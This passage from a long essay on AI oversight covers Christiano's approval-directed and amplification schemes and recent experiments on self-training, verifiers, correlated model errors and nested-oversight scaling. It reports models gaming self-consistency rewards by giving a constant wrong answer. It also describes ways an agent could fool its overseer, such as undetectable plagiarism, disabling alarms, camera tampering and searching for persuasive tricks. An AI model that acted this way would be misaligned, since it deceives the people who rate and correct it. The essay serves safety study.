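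The experiment left the hardest parts of the proposal untested. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, says that using a real human would have introduced complications, and calls the tasks toy problems. The researchers knew how to split each problem correctly. Nobody knows how to do that for most of a bakery's decisions, let alone a government's. The researchers also chose training questions that covered all the sub-questions, so they didn't need Christiano's repair. X learned by imitation, so it was never rewarded for giving answers that impressed H.

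### Models that vote on their own answers

Researchers have since trained much larger models on the models' own judgments, usually to reduce the need for human labels rather than to test the 2014 proposal. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct, rewarded every attempt that matched it, and repeated this as the model changed.

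The model improved at first, and at its best it roughly doubled its original score on competition problems outside its training set. With two of the three sets of training problems, it did about as well as a model rewarded for true answers. With the third, a harder set called DAPO, it peaked at 75% of that model's final performance after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed. After the collapse, it wrote nearly random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

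*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a model whose reward rose sharply as its accuracy fell. This happened because the voting scheme that set the reward is an agreeable overseer. It gives a 1 to the model's most common answer, so a model that always gives the same answer gets the maximum reward.

In this 2026 paper, a model trained on its own votes correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. It got full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

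A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) explains both the early gains and the later trouble. Rewarding the majority pushes the model towards the answer it already thinks most likely, until it gives that answer every time. Suppose a model faces 100 problems. On 60 of them its most common answer is correct, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40 its most common answer is wrong, and it is right 20% of the time. Its average score is 38%. If voting makes it always give its most common answer, its score rises to 60%, but it can no longer solve any of the other 40. (In practice, learning one problem can change the answers to others, for better or worse.)

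Stopping early avoids the collapse, but Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, so someone outside the loop still has to supply some correct answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists other safeguards. One is to take part of the reward from a teacher model that changes only slowly, much like the averaging in the 2018 experiment. Another is to monitor whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervene before a wrong majority takes hold. The survey notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers, and that agreement gives no independent guarantee of correctness.

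*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as still unclear when training without labels works. The paper examines whether the errors in the votes across whole batches of problems have something in common. Errors that pull the model in different directions may largely cancel out, but errors that all pull the same way will not.

### A proof that training settles, but not on the truth

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for one kind of self-training, in which a model's reward for a reply is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that reply. In the simplest version, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model starts with 60% on one answer and 40% on another, the leading answer rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% in four successive rounds.

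κ measures a model's lack of confidence. It is the average over all prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely reply. If that probability is a quarter on every prompt, κ is 4. Long replies can make κ very large. If the most likely reply to every prompt has 100 words, and the model gives each successive word a probability of 90%, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.00003 and κ is about 38,000.

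When κ is high, a single round of training can easily fail. But Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of the starting κ shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds, because each round acts as a contraction on κ. The remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples per round. The proof assumes that the probability the model gives its most likely reply never drops below some minimum, and that this reply always stays clearly more likely than the runner-up.

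"Error" here means that the model gives too little probability to the starting model's most probable reply, whether or not that reply is correct. A model that was 60% sure that the bakery's deadline was 1 October would become almost certain of it, and this would count as success under the theorem. So the result shows that training of this kind can settle, whereas training with the contrary overseer never does, but what it settles on depends on the starting model.

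Training can also collapse when rewards aren't circular. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lin in which a coding model's performance improved and then dropped sharply within a single run, sometimes almost to zero. An automatic check tested whether each program was correct, so the model couldn't raise its reward by agreeing with itself. Two common ways of keeping a model close to its earlier versions didn't prevent the collapse. So even an overseer with perfect ratings might need to watch for training going wrong.

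### Training the rater as well

An overseer who consults Arthur is supposed to look for reasons why a proposal is bad, not just count votes. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to do this for mathematical proofs. It reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors, or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. They trained it to match the scores of human experts.

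This left a loophole. The verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the problems it listed. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. It too learned from experts, who had graded a sample of the verifier's reports. When the verifier's reward included this judgment, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. (The meta-verifier itself supplied those quality figures, so they aren't independent evidence.)

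A third model was rewarded for both writing proofs and assessing them. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the honesty and quality of the self-assessment made up 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof received 0.24 if it admitted this with a sound explanation, and nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. Before this training, a model asked to write and judge a proof in a single response tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

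As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers had it examine each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every problem it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no problems, the proof got a score of 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

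The final model both wrote and checked the proofs, so it consulted itself much as Arthur's overseer consults Arthur. Human experts graded its best proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90.

Having experts supply the original standard for both proofs and reports probably helped it avoid what happened to the voting models. It probably also helped that each check was easier than the one before, because confirming a reported flaw takes less skill than finding it. Hugh's questions should likewise get smaller at each level. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) adds some evidence that skill at checking carries over to solving. On six mathematics benchmarks, models trained only to check their own solutions solved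 problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better.

According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the most consequential open question about such methods is whether training a verifier this way escapes the circularity or only moves it. It could move into the automatic labels. If each examination of a proof has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 examinations will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the model never recognises that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it, and the proof will go into the next round's training data with a score of 1.

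## What makes the resulting judgments good

Ratings can satisfy the equation, and training can reach them, even if Hugh and all his helpers wrongly believe that October has 30 days. Consultation makes Hugh a better judge only if he and Arthur meet conditions that the equation doesn't guarantee. Hugh must be able to split hard questions into parts he can handle, and mistakes in those parts must not accumulate faster than he removes them. Each new Arthur must also be close enough to the previous one that an overseer with the previous Arthur's help can judge it.

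### Splitting hard questions

*Towards formalizing universality*, a post on when such schemes can be trusted, says they seem to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. Some questions are easy to break into smaller ones. In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano imagines a helper that can't say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but knows how people measure solubility and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. Hugh can therefore get the answer by asking three easier questions. Choosing where to live takes more work but splits just as well. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 10 features to check, Hugh could send out 60,000 copies of himself and have other copies combine the reports.

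Neither example requires anyone to learn a difficult idea. Christiano raised the harder case in *Implementing our considered judgment*. A four-year-old who could consult his own considered judgment about political economy would probably give no better an answer than his first reaction. The same might be true of an adult with only a few seconds per question. Even at chess, the child would play terribly, although an adult with the same help would probably play perfectly by working backwards from checkmate.

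Christiano hoped that the adult is above a threshold of competence, which he called universality. Above it, more consultation would keep improving the adult's judgment on any subject. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?", and a few days give him time to use the answer. Chess gives this some support, because anyone who can apply the rules reliably and compare the results is already competent enough, but nobody has shown the same for political economy. If there is no general threshold, the child's failure is a bad sign for Hugh, who may look much like the child to someone far cleverer. Christiano thought the scheme might still be worth having in that case, since Hugh's considered judgment would probably be much wiser than his unaided judgment.

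Ought points out that workers who can consult each other and pass pointers can carry out any computation, because each can perform one step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows simple rules one at a time. This takes so little skill that a patient child could do it, but the quality of the answer would then come from whoever wrote the program, not from the child's judgment.

This is the core of Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky compared the scheme to John Searle's Chinese room, where a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules. Perhaps the room understands Chinese, but the man still can't use Chinese to order the food he likes. Similarly, thousands of decent people could each carry out one step of a plan that none of them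 understands, and their decency would have no effect on the plan.

Yudkowsky's test case was a team whose members each work for one day. They start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing out the full table of them. He chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in a design. He could see how the team might run a program that made the discovery, but not how its members could understand it well enough to tell whether someone was using it for good or ill.

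Christiano had posed much the same puzzle in *Capability amplification*, where he asked how people with one day each and no knowledge of calculus could write a very good textbook on general relativity. If no one can learn the theory in a day, the understanding has to be spread across many people who still manage to write correct sentences together. He thought this sounded hard, but he was more hopeful in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, where he guessed that a ten-level tree of people might be about enough to reach the theory. He gave no decomposition to support the guess, so it is weak evidence that the puzzle can be solved.

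In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that a system of well-meaning parts can behave badly, but he expected trouble only if something in the system was optimising for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without introducing the problem, and repeat. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether people can decompose intellectual work, which experiments could settle.

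Christiano also conceded that the scheme can't do better than letting a person think for as long as he likes. Yudkowsky illustrated this limit with a Go-playing network whose moves improve the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Engineers could train a second network to produce in one step the moves the first reaches after 100 rounds, and then run the second for longer. This saves time but doesn't raise the limit on how well the networks can play, because neither is trained on the results of games. Christiano didn't consider this a strong objection, since he expected people to arrive at good enough answers eventually. His reply depends on the same hope about the threshold, so anyone who doubts the threshold has no reason to accept it.

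### How much one person must hold in his head

The time each person gets may matter more than the number of people. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the LessWrong version of the same criticism, one participant thought that large teams of scientists working a week each could plausibly reproduce any human intellectual progress. But he doubted that 10 million scientists working ten minutes each could replace one scientist working for a week. If it takes two days to learn what the others have found so far, a scientist with a week has five days left to add something, but a scientist with one day never catches up.

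Christiano replied that a team can divide the knowledge as well as the work. One person might be responsible for the claim that a theory satisfies condition A and another for the claim that it satisfies condition B, with nobody holding the whole theory. He argued that a team can divide anything people can formalise in this way, including calculus, and that intuition is only a faster way to reach the same conclusions. For creative leaps, he proposed that the team search through many candidate ideas and judge each one. Another participant doubted that this would work for open-ended science and engineering, where so much of what earlier workers learned may matter that each new worker would spend his only week reading it.

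If the search works, Hugh only has to recognise good ideas, which is all that approval requires of him. This may not make the assumption much weaker. Christiano wrote in *Capability amplification* that the gap between judging arguments and solving problems is probably superficial. A team that could reliably judge any argument could build a good one a step at a time, so a team that can't solve a problem may not be able to judge the solutions either.

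Some knowledge can't be used in pieces. Wei Dai gave the example of translation. A fluent speaker of French and English may be able to use what he knows only by reading a whole sentence in context. If he sees one word at a time, he can offer little more than a dictionary could.

Christiano turned this into a precise obstruction. Suppose Hugh's brain contains a random function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to find its value for a string is to read him the string at one bit per second. If each consultation lasts N seconds, no number of consultations can reveal f for a string longer than N bits, because Hugh never hears the whole string in any one consultation and the values of f for shorter strings give no information about its value for this one.

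He proposed continuing to divide tasks anyway and accepting the loss. The helpers might know no French, but they could still decide to learn it from books and recordings. On this view, the helpers need a good policy for learning from evidence, but they don't need to start with everything Hugh has learned in his life. *Capability amplification* applies the same reasoning to Hugh's values. An agent that understood them only roughly could still keep him in control and be cautious until it had learned more.

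In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that Hugh's sense of what a request means, and of what would count as helping, may also be as hard to divide as his French. Language is often ambiguous in ways that only a fluent speaker notices, so helpers that work on fragments would take requests too literally without realising it. If Hugh asked such a system to make him some money, it might break into his bank undetectably because it failed to predict that he would object. Christiano regarded this as a failure of competence that a reasonable agent could avoid, and thought Hugh would still be able to correct the system afterwards.

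Learning from outside doesn't obviously solve Wei Dai's problem. If the helpers do little more than carry out literal instructions, it isn't clear what they add to ordinary machine learning from the same books and recordings. They could also learn about helpfulness by questioning people, but then they face the original choice: long conversations might corrupt the person, and short ones miss most of what he knows. For example, Hugh may distrust one of his bakery's suppliers because of the overall tone of a letter, but a helper that reads only one line of it won't share his suspicion.

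### What happened when people tried it

Ought set out to test these claims with people. Its *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment with short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid.

The participants identified some arguments for false claims by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. This difficulty is serious because one person can read a film review in minutes, so the task was far easier than those that would require the method. Ought expected larger trees, more varied evidence and better guidelines to help. It later turned to building Elicit, a research assistant based on language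 models.

In 2018, Christiano told Yudkowsky's readers that people could probably learn, with moderate training, to divide a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors". He expected good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, he said that work on somewhat easier physics questions was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than he had hoped. He suggested that the reader check again in a year and count a lack of improvement as further evidence.

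These results make the assumption harder to take for granted, but they don't refute it, since a few years of small experiments can't show that people will never find a good way to divide such questions. The later experiments with recursive language models similarly found large gains on tasks that a program can split up mechanically, but gave little evidence about other tasks.

### Removing errors faster than they arise

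Even if Hugh can divide every question, he'll sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each overseer splits his question into three, makes a mistake of his own 1% of the time, and also gets the answer wrong if any of the three replies is wrong. Let p be the chance of a wrong answer at one depth. At the next depth, the answer is right only if the overseer and all three helpers are right, so the chance that it is wrong is

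1 − 0.99 × (1 − p)³.

At depth 3 there are 40 chances to go wrong, and the answer is wrong a third of the time. One remedy is to ask three helpers each sub-question and take the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which replaces p in the formula and is about 0.03% when p is 1%.

| Depth | One reply each, own error 1% | Three replies each, own error 1% | Three replies each, own error 10% |
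|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 33% | 1.1% | 56% |
| 4 | 70% | 1.1% | 94% |

If Hugh's own error rate is 1%, the vote keeps the total near 1.1% at any depth, but at 10% errors grow despite the vote. The turning point is about 3%, so a modest difference in Hugh's care can determine whether a deep tree is nearly perfect or nearly useless. Christiano noticed this other kind of competence threshold, and his hope that Hugh can remove errors faster than they arise depends on Hugh meeting it.

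Taking more votes on each sub-question raises the turning point. When an overseer's own error is 10%, five replies to each sub-question are still not enough, but with seven the total error settles near 11%. Each overseer then makes 21 consultations instead of three, so a tree of depth 3 takes 9,724 evaluations instead of 40.

The model is pessimistic in some ways, since Hugh would notice many wrong replies and two helpers who are both wrong might not agree. But it is optimistic in assuming that right answers always agree. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each helper picks at random. If the helpers with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting never gets the error rate below 1%.

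He therefore suggested that three agents discuss the question, each propose an action, and then vote for every proposal they approve of. This helps if the agents are at least somewhat better than chance at recognising good proposals. The method is harder to apply when the task takes many steps. If the agents choose one member's plan and that member later fails, the other two may not understand the plan well enough to finish it, so all three need to develop a shared plan from the start.

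Voting and discussion also take time that the agents could have spent on the question. Each round of consultation makes the system more able but less reliable, and each round of checking does the reverse. Suppose consultation adds three units of ability and makes errors four times as common, while checking removes one unit and makes errors a quarter as common. Alternating them gains two units per cycle without losing reliability. If checking removed four units, the system would lose one unit per cycle. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but by no means certain, that the gain from consultation would exceed the loss from checking.

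### Why approval is less fragile

The approval version is partly protected against random slips because Arthur acts on an expected rating. If Hugh misjudges 1% of the time, the expected rating changes by at most 0.01. In the bakery, sending the contract should get 0.3 and asking the mill for an earlier announcement should get 0.9. Even if a third of Hugh's ratings were wrong in the worst possible way, the expected ratings would be about 0.53 and 0.60, and Arthur would still ask the mill.

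The instances that Hugh consults choose their replies in the same way, so mistakes that average out at one level don't get passed up to the next. This is an advantage over a tree of copies, where Hugh gets an answer from one person, who may have made a mistake. This advantage requires Arthur to predict the ratings accurately.

Averaging doesn't help with a mistake that Hugh makes every time, like his belief about October. The 1% error rate in the model could also mean that Hugh always gets the same one question in a hundred wrong. His copies would all get that question wrong too, so three votes would be no more accurate than one, and a tree of depth 3 would again be wrong a third of the time.

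### When the helpers share their mistakes

*Borrowed Judgment*, an online essay on verification, traces the case for voting to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 and to John von Neumann's 1956 proof that engineers can build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. Under Condorcet's theorem, if each judge is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows. But the judges must be independent, and instances of Arthur may not be, because they have had the same training.

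In the error model, voting can't keep errors from growing if the helpers share too many of their mistakes. Suppose that when one helper makes a mistake, the other two also make it with probability s. At least a fraction s of the errors then survive the vote. Each overseer depends on three sub-answers, so the errors he inherits are about 3s times as common as those one level down. If s is above a third, errors grow with depth even though three helpers vote on every reply. If s is a half, they grow by about 50% per level, and each overseer adds his own mistakes.

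Language models do share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

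That 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the s of the model. It still suggests that replacing two of Hugh's three Arthurs with competitors' systems would add less independence than one might hope.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. This adjustment is needed because two accurate models often agree simply because they are both right. The paper found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable. Both findings are a problem for an overseer who relies on Arthur to rate Arthur, since no judge could resemble Arthur more closely.

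More encouragingly, the same paper reports that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more when the two knew different things. Hugh might therefore contribute something that another instance of Arthur couldn't, even after Arthur has overtaken him on most subjects, since Hugh's errors come from a different source.

### Keeping questions too small to be dangerous

Shared weaknesses are worst when a particular text triggers them. If a clever argument would persuade one Hugh to sabotage the work, it would also persuade ten copies of him, and they would all vote the same way. Christiano proposed preventing this by dividing questions so finely that no helper reads enough to be persuaded.

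He made this more precise by imagining a process that produces questions at random, and measuring a question's complexity by how unlikely the process is to produce it. Half the time, the process takes a random question and picks one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If answering a question raises 16 sub-questions, the process has a 1 in 16 chance of picking a particular one, which becomes 1 in 32 because it uses this method only half the time.

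So a sub-question is simpler than the original if it could have come from enough other questions. If each possible original has less than a 1/32 chance of being the source, the sub-question is more probable than any of them. "What date is 90 days before 31 December?" easily meets this condition because it could come from questions about thousands of contracts. "Do clauses 2 and 3 of this contract conflict?" may not, because it reveals almost everything about the question it came from.

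The process ends in basic questions that nobody can divide further, and people would have to check that none of these is dangerous. Christiano estimated that one person testing a question every 30 seconds could get through about 200,000 in a year, so ten people could test two million. He thought it feasible, with some effort to look for the worst cases first, to find out whether 100 million random questions included a dangerous one. He felt fairly safe relying on that many and quite unsafe relying on 10³⁰, but didn't know where in between the danger would begin. He also expected that his definition of complexity would need replacing.

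Wei Dai's objection applies fully here. The smaller the questions, the less of Hugh's knowledge is preserved, including what he knows about being helpful. One commenter on Wei Dai's post thought that helpers who see a lot could be competent but might turn against their user, while helpers who see very little could be trustworthy but incompetent. He wasn't sure that any size in between would make them good enough at both. Nobody has found one, and the bakery example shows why it may be difficult, since Hugh noticed the conflicting deadlines only because he had three replies in front of him at once.

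### Taking small enough steps

Christiano's bootstrapping needs each Arthur to be only slightly smarter than its overseer. In his discussion with Yudkowsky's readers, he said critics tend to imagine a huge gap. He thought the gap could be small even if amplification failed, because engineers could choose to train a slightly weaker system first. If amplification worked, the overseer would be smarter than Arthur.

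The reply is that developers may be unable to build even the first trustworthy helper. Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A Go program that played so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that scholars couldn't tell them apart would be harder to build than one that beat him. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could faithfully imitate even an ordinary person for a day might therefore have to be very powerful, and its makers would have no earlier helper to oversee it. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation, but hoped that imperfect helpers would be less capable without becoming dangerous.

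Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the size of the gap affects oversight in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and gave the players Elo ratings, which chess federations use to predict who will win. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. In their framework, a model's rating at an oversight game rises in a straight line with its general ability, between a floor where it is incompetent and a ceiling where further ability doesn't help.

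They tested the framework on a version of Nim, a simple mathematical game, and then applied it to four games meant to resemble oversight. From the fitted curves they calculated how well *nested* oversight would do, in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. These are their estimates of the chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

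| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden killers | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The chances were lower still for stronger systems. Only debate gave the overseer even odds, which is too low for a system that could do serious harm. But the games assume that every system tries to defeat its overseer, which need not be true of an Arthur that wants high ratings for its present action. The figures also come from fitted curves rather than from training a chain of models on one another's judgments.

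The overseer's chance of success depends on the number of steps. Suppose Hugh wants to oversee a system 800 points above him, every step has to succeed, and each point of ability counts equally for both sides. Suppose also that overseeing is easier than evading, which gives the overseer an advantage of 400 points. In a single step, he is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 400 points give him even odds at each step, or 25% overall. Four steps of 200 give him 33%, but eight steps of 100 give only 27%, because he has eight chances to fail. Engels and colleagues likewise found a best number of steps, which depends on the game.

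Without the head start, small steps don't help. The overseer has a 1.0% chance in a single step and 0.8% in two. So in this model, the case for a gradual sequence depends on whatever gives the overseer his advantage. In Christiano's proposal, that would have to be the extra time and the consultations, so the earlier doubts about whether consultations make Hugh better apply here too.

### Where long chains of advice drift

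In the error model, answers are either right or wrong, but messages between people have other qualities, such as tone and confidence, that can also pass from level to level. One contributor to the debate about HCH used the idea of an attractor to describe this, meaning a set of messages that leads its readers to write more messages from the same set.

His example was very sad text. A Hugh who reads a very sad question might ask his own helpers very sad questions, and they would do the same. This could happen even in a finite tree with only one consistent answer, so limiting the depth or making questions smaller doesn't rule it out. Answers on the way up are less predictable, because Hugh also considers his own question and the other replies, but they may still stay within some set most of the time. If each Hugh has a 90% chance of passing a quality on, it has an even chance of surviving about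 seven levels, and if the chance is 99%, about 69 levels.

An attractor also has to recover from small copying errors. The text V, which makes everyone who reads it copy it out, is a poor candidate because one such error might ruin the effect. A common human tendency is a better candidate because if a message is slightly less gloomy or self-important than usual, a reader with that tendency will restore what was missing. The contributor therefore expected the most likely attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. They needn't be malicious, but they would push Hugh towards unusual states of mind and make his answers worse.

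The contributor saw no reason to expect a single attractor that contained all good reasoning regardless of the question, though they mentioned that good reasoning might also be an attractor, with each careful answer prompting more careful answers. Sad answers about flour and physics can be sad in much the same way, whereas good answers about them have little in common except that each suits its question. A Hugh who passes on carefulness as a *style* may produce wrong answers that are well organised and cite considerations on both sides.

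The problem is greatest for questions on which Hugh might need to change his mind. Suppose he starts with a mistaken philosophical outlook. His helpers share it, so they interpret each other's findings in the same way. He could tell them to search widely for arguments that might change his view, but the arguments that reached him would be the ones that people like him are most likely to pass on. The contributor concluded that HCH's answers to such questions would depend heavily on the outlook Hugh happened to start with.

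Another participant replied that this argument would also apply to the people being imitated. If people could plausibly solve a problem, then enough reliable imitations of them should solve it too, and if the imitations would drift into a bad attractor, the people themselves would probably have done so in time. The contributor accepted part of this but replied that ordinary research involves people with different temperaments, whereas HCH copies only one person. A person also retains far more from one day to the next than he could put in a message to a stranger.

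Designers could remove some of those differences by imitating a whole community that argues on a forum, giving each round of work more than two weeks, and asking for useful thoughts instead of a final answer. A forum of different people would probably be less likely to get stuck in one mood than a hierarchy of Hughs. But the 2014 proposal has one Hugh and one Arthur at every level, and even language models from different companies have made many of the same mistakes.

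## Whether the consulted copy has reason to help

The errors in the last section came from accident or habit. A consulted Arthur can also cause errors by giving the reply that Hugh would rate highest. If a false reply would get a better rating than any true one, Arthur gives the false reply, even if it knows the truth.

A consulted copy therefore helps only under three conditions. Training has to produce an Arthur that cares only about the rating of its present reply. Hugh has to rate honest and useful replies above the rest, so he must know, or be able to find out, whatever Arthur knows about them. Arthur's search must not find a reply that gets a high rating for some other reason, such as a strange effect on the person who reads it. If any of these conditions fails, Hugh can get harmful advice from a copy that followed its rule exactly.

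### Knowing what Arthur knows

Christiano calls the problem of judging an agent that may know things its judge doesn't *informed oversight*. In the short formal version in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, agent A produces an action y, and a stronger agent B gives it the reward B(y). B wants A to try its best to maximise some quantity U. This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict where B's estimates are wrong. A then has no better way to get a high reward than to maximise U. According to Arbital, this is difficult to achieve even when B is smarter than A.

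An overseer can be smarter than the agent it rates and still know less about what the agent did, as in one of Christiano's early examples, plagiarism in art. Suppose Hugh asks an instance of Arthur for a new slogan for the bakery. Arthur can write an original one that Hugh would rate 0.6, or copy one from an old advertisement that Hugh would rate 0.8 if he didn't recognise it and 0 if he did. Arthur knows which slogan it copied, but Hugh might have to search every advertisement ever printed to find it.

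Hugh doesn't need to catch every theft. If he recognises a copied slogan with probability q, the slogan's expected rating is 0.8(1 − q), which is below 0.6 once q is above 25%. But this calculation holds only if Arthur can't tell which thefts Hugh would catch. If Arthur knows ten suitable slogans and can predict that Hugh would recognise nine of them, it copies the tenth and expects a rating of 0.8, despite Hugh's 90% detection rate.

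Arthur's knowledge can also come from experience that is hard to put into words. Christiano discussed an agent that defends a computer network. After trying many defences, it may have learned that a certain settings change works, although its overseer can't see why. If the overseer approves only of changes he understands, the agent can't use much of what it has learned, and a less careful developer's agent will outperform it. If he approves of changes because no alarms went off after similar ones, he may reward a change that disables the alarm.

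Christiano pointed out that this can happen even if the overseer never waits for the result of the current action. "Things like this have worked before" is a normal reason to approve an action, and an overseer could hardly do without it. But using it brings past outcomes into his judgment, along with any errors in how he measured them.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described a similar gap as an open problem central to alignment. In their example, one model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions that lead to good predictions. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The predictive model may "know" about the tampering, but an overseer who looks only at the predicted pictures won't.

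Informed oversight requires Hugh to know the facts Arthur relies on, but not to understand everything about how Arthur works. Christiano compared it to linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Fitting the line by hand would be tedious, but the program probably relies on no fact about the data that its user couldn't know. The ideal would be an overseer who, in the words of an Alignment Newsletter issue about Christiano's later work on universality, "knows everything that any other agent could know".

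Consultation is supposed to bring Hugh closer to this ideal. He can ask another instance whether the slogan is original. It had the same training, so it may recognise the advertisement too. If it replies "No, a bakery in Leeds used it in 1962, and here is the page", Hugh can look at the page, and the reply gets a high rating because he can see that it is true.

This works less well for the network defence. A second instance may share the first one's sense that the new settings disable the alarm, but unless it can give evidence its own overseer would accept, it gets no more credit for a true warning than for a false one. The second instance also doesn't know about choices the first made privately. If Hugh asks for a "random" list of deliveries to inspect and the first instance leaves out the flour mill's, the second can see only that the mill is missing, which could have happened by chance.

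Hugh can take longer than Arthur over all this if he rates few enough decisions. Christiano's rule of thumb was that an overseer that needs ten times the agent's resources to run should rate fewer than a tenth of the agent's decisions, which keeps the resources spent on careful judging manageable. It is harder to guarantee that Hugh's explicit investigation finds everything Arthur learned from its training, and Christiano didn't claim to know how to do this.

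### Searching until Hugh makes a mistake

A commenter on Christiano's 2014 post described an unlimited version of Arthur's search, in which an immensely powerful computer runs an exact simulation of Hugh. For every action Arthur could take, a simulated Hugh reads a detailed description and turns a dial to show how much he approves, and Arthur takes the action with the highest reading. The commenter expected the search to find a description that brainwashes the simulated Hugh into turning the dial all the way up.

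The number of possible texts makes this plausible. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ twenty-word sequences. If one in 10⁵⁰ of them had such an effect on Hugh, an exhaustive search would find ten billion.

Christiano first replied that Arthur should ask for ratings of single actions rather than whole plans. With 1,000 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 10³⁰ plans, but choosing one action at a time requires predicting only 10,000 ratings, so Arthur has far fewer chances to find something that confuses Hugh. Christiano also noted that a brainwashing plan does its harm when someone describes it to Hugh, not when Arthur carries it out.

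That second point is much less reassuring when Hugh consults Arthur, because the action is then text for Hugh to read. If a reply about clause 2 would have a strange effect on the Hugh who rates it, it may well have the same effect on the Hugh who asked.

Christiano's main reply was that Hugh should be smarter than the process that proposes actions, which is the aim of iterated amplification. He conceded that even a stupid process will find something Hugh misjudges if it searches for long enough, so the amount of searching matters as well as the intelligence of the process. Suppose one candidate reply in 10,000 contains an excellent idea, and one in a million is a trick that Hugh would rate above everything else.

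| Replies considered | Chance of finding an excellent idea | Chance of finding a trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An Arthur that stops at 10,000 gets most of the benefit with little of the danger, and one that continues to ten million almost certainly tricks Hugh. If tricks were as common as excellent ideas, there would be no good place to stop. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they probably depend on the question. A false date is easy to check, but a bad argument about whether to expand the bakery might sound better than a good one.

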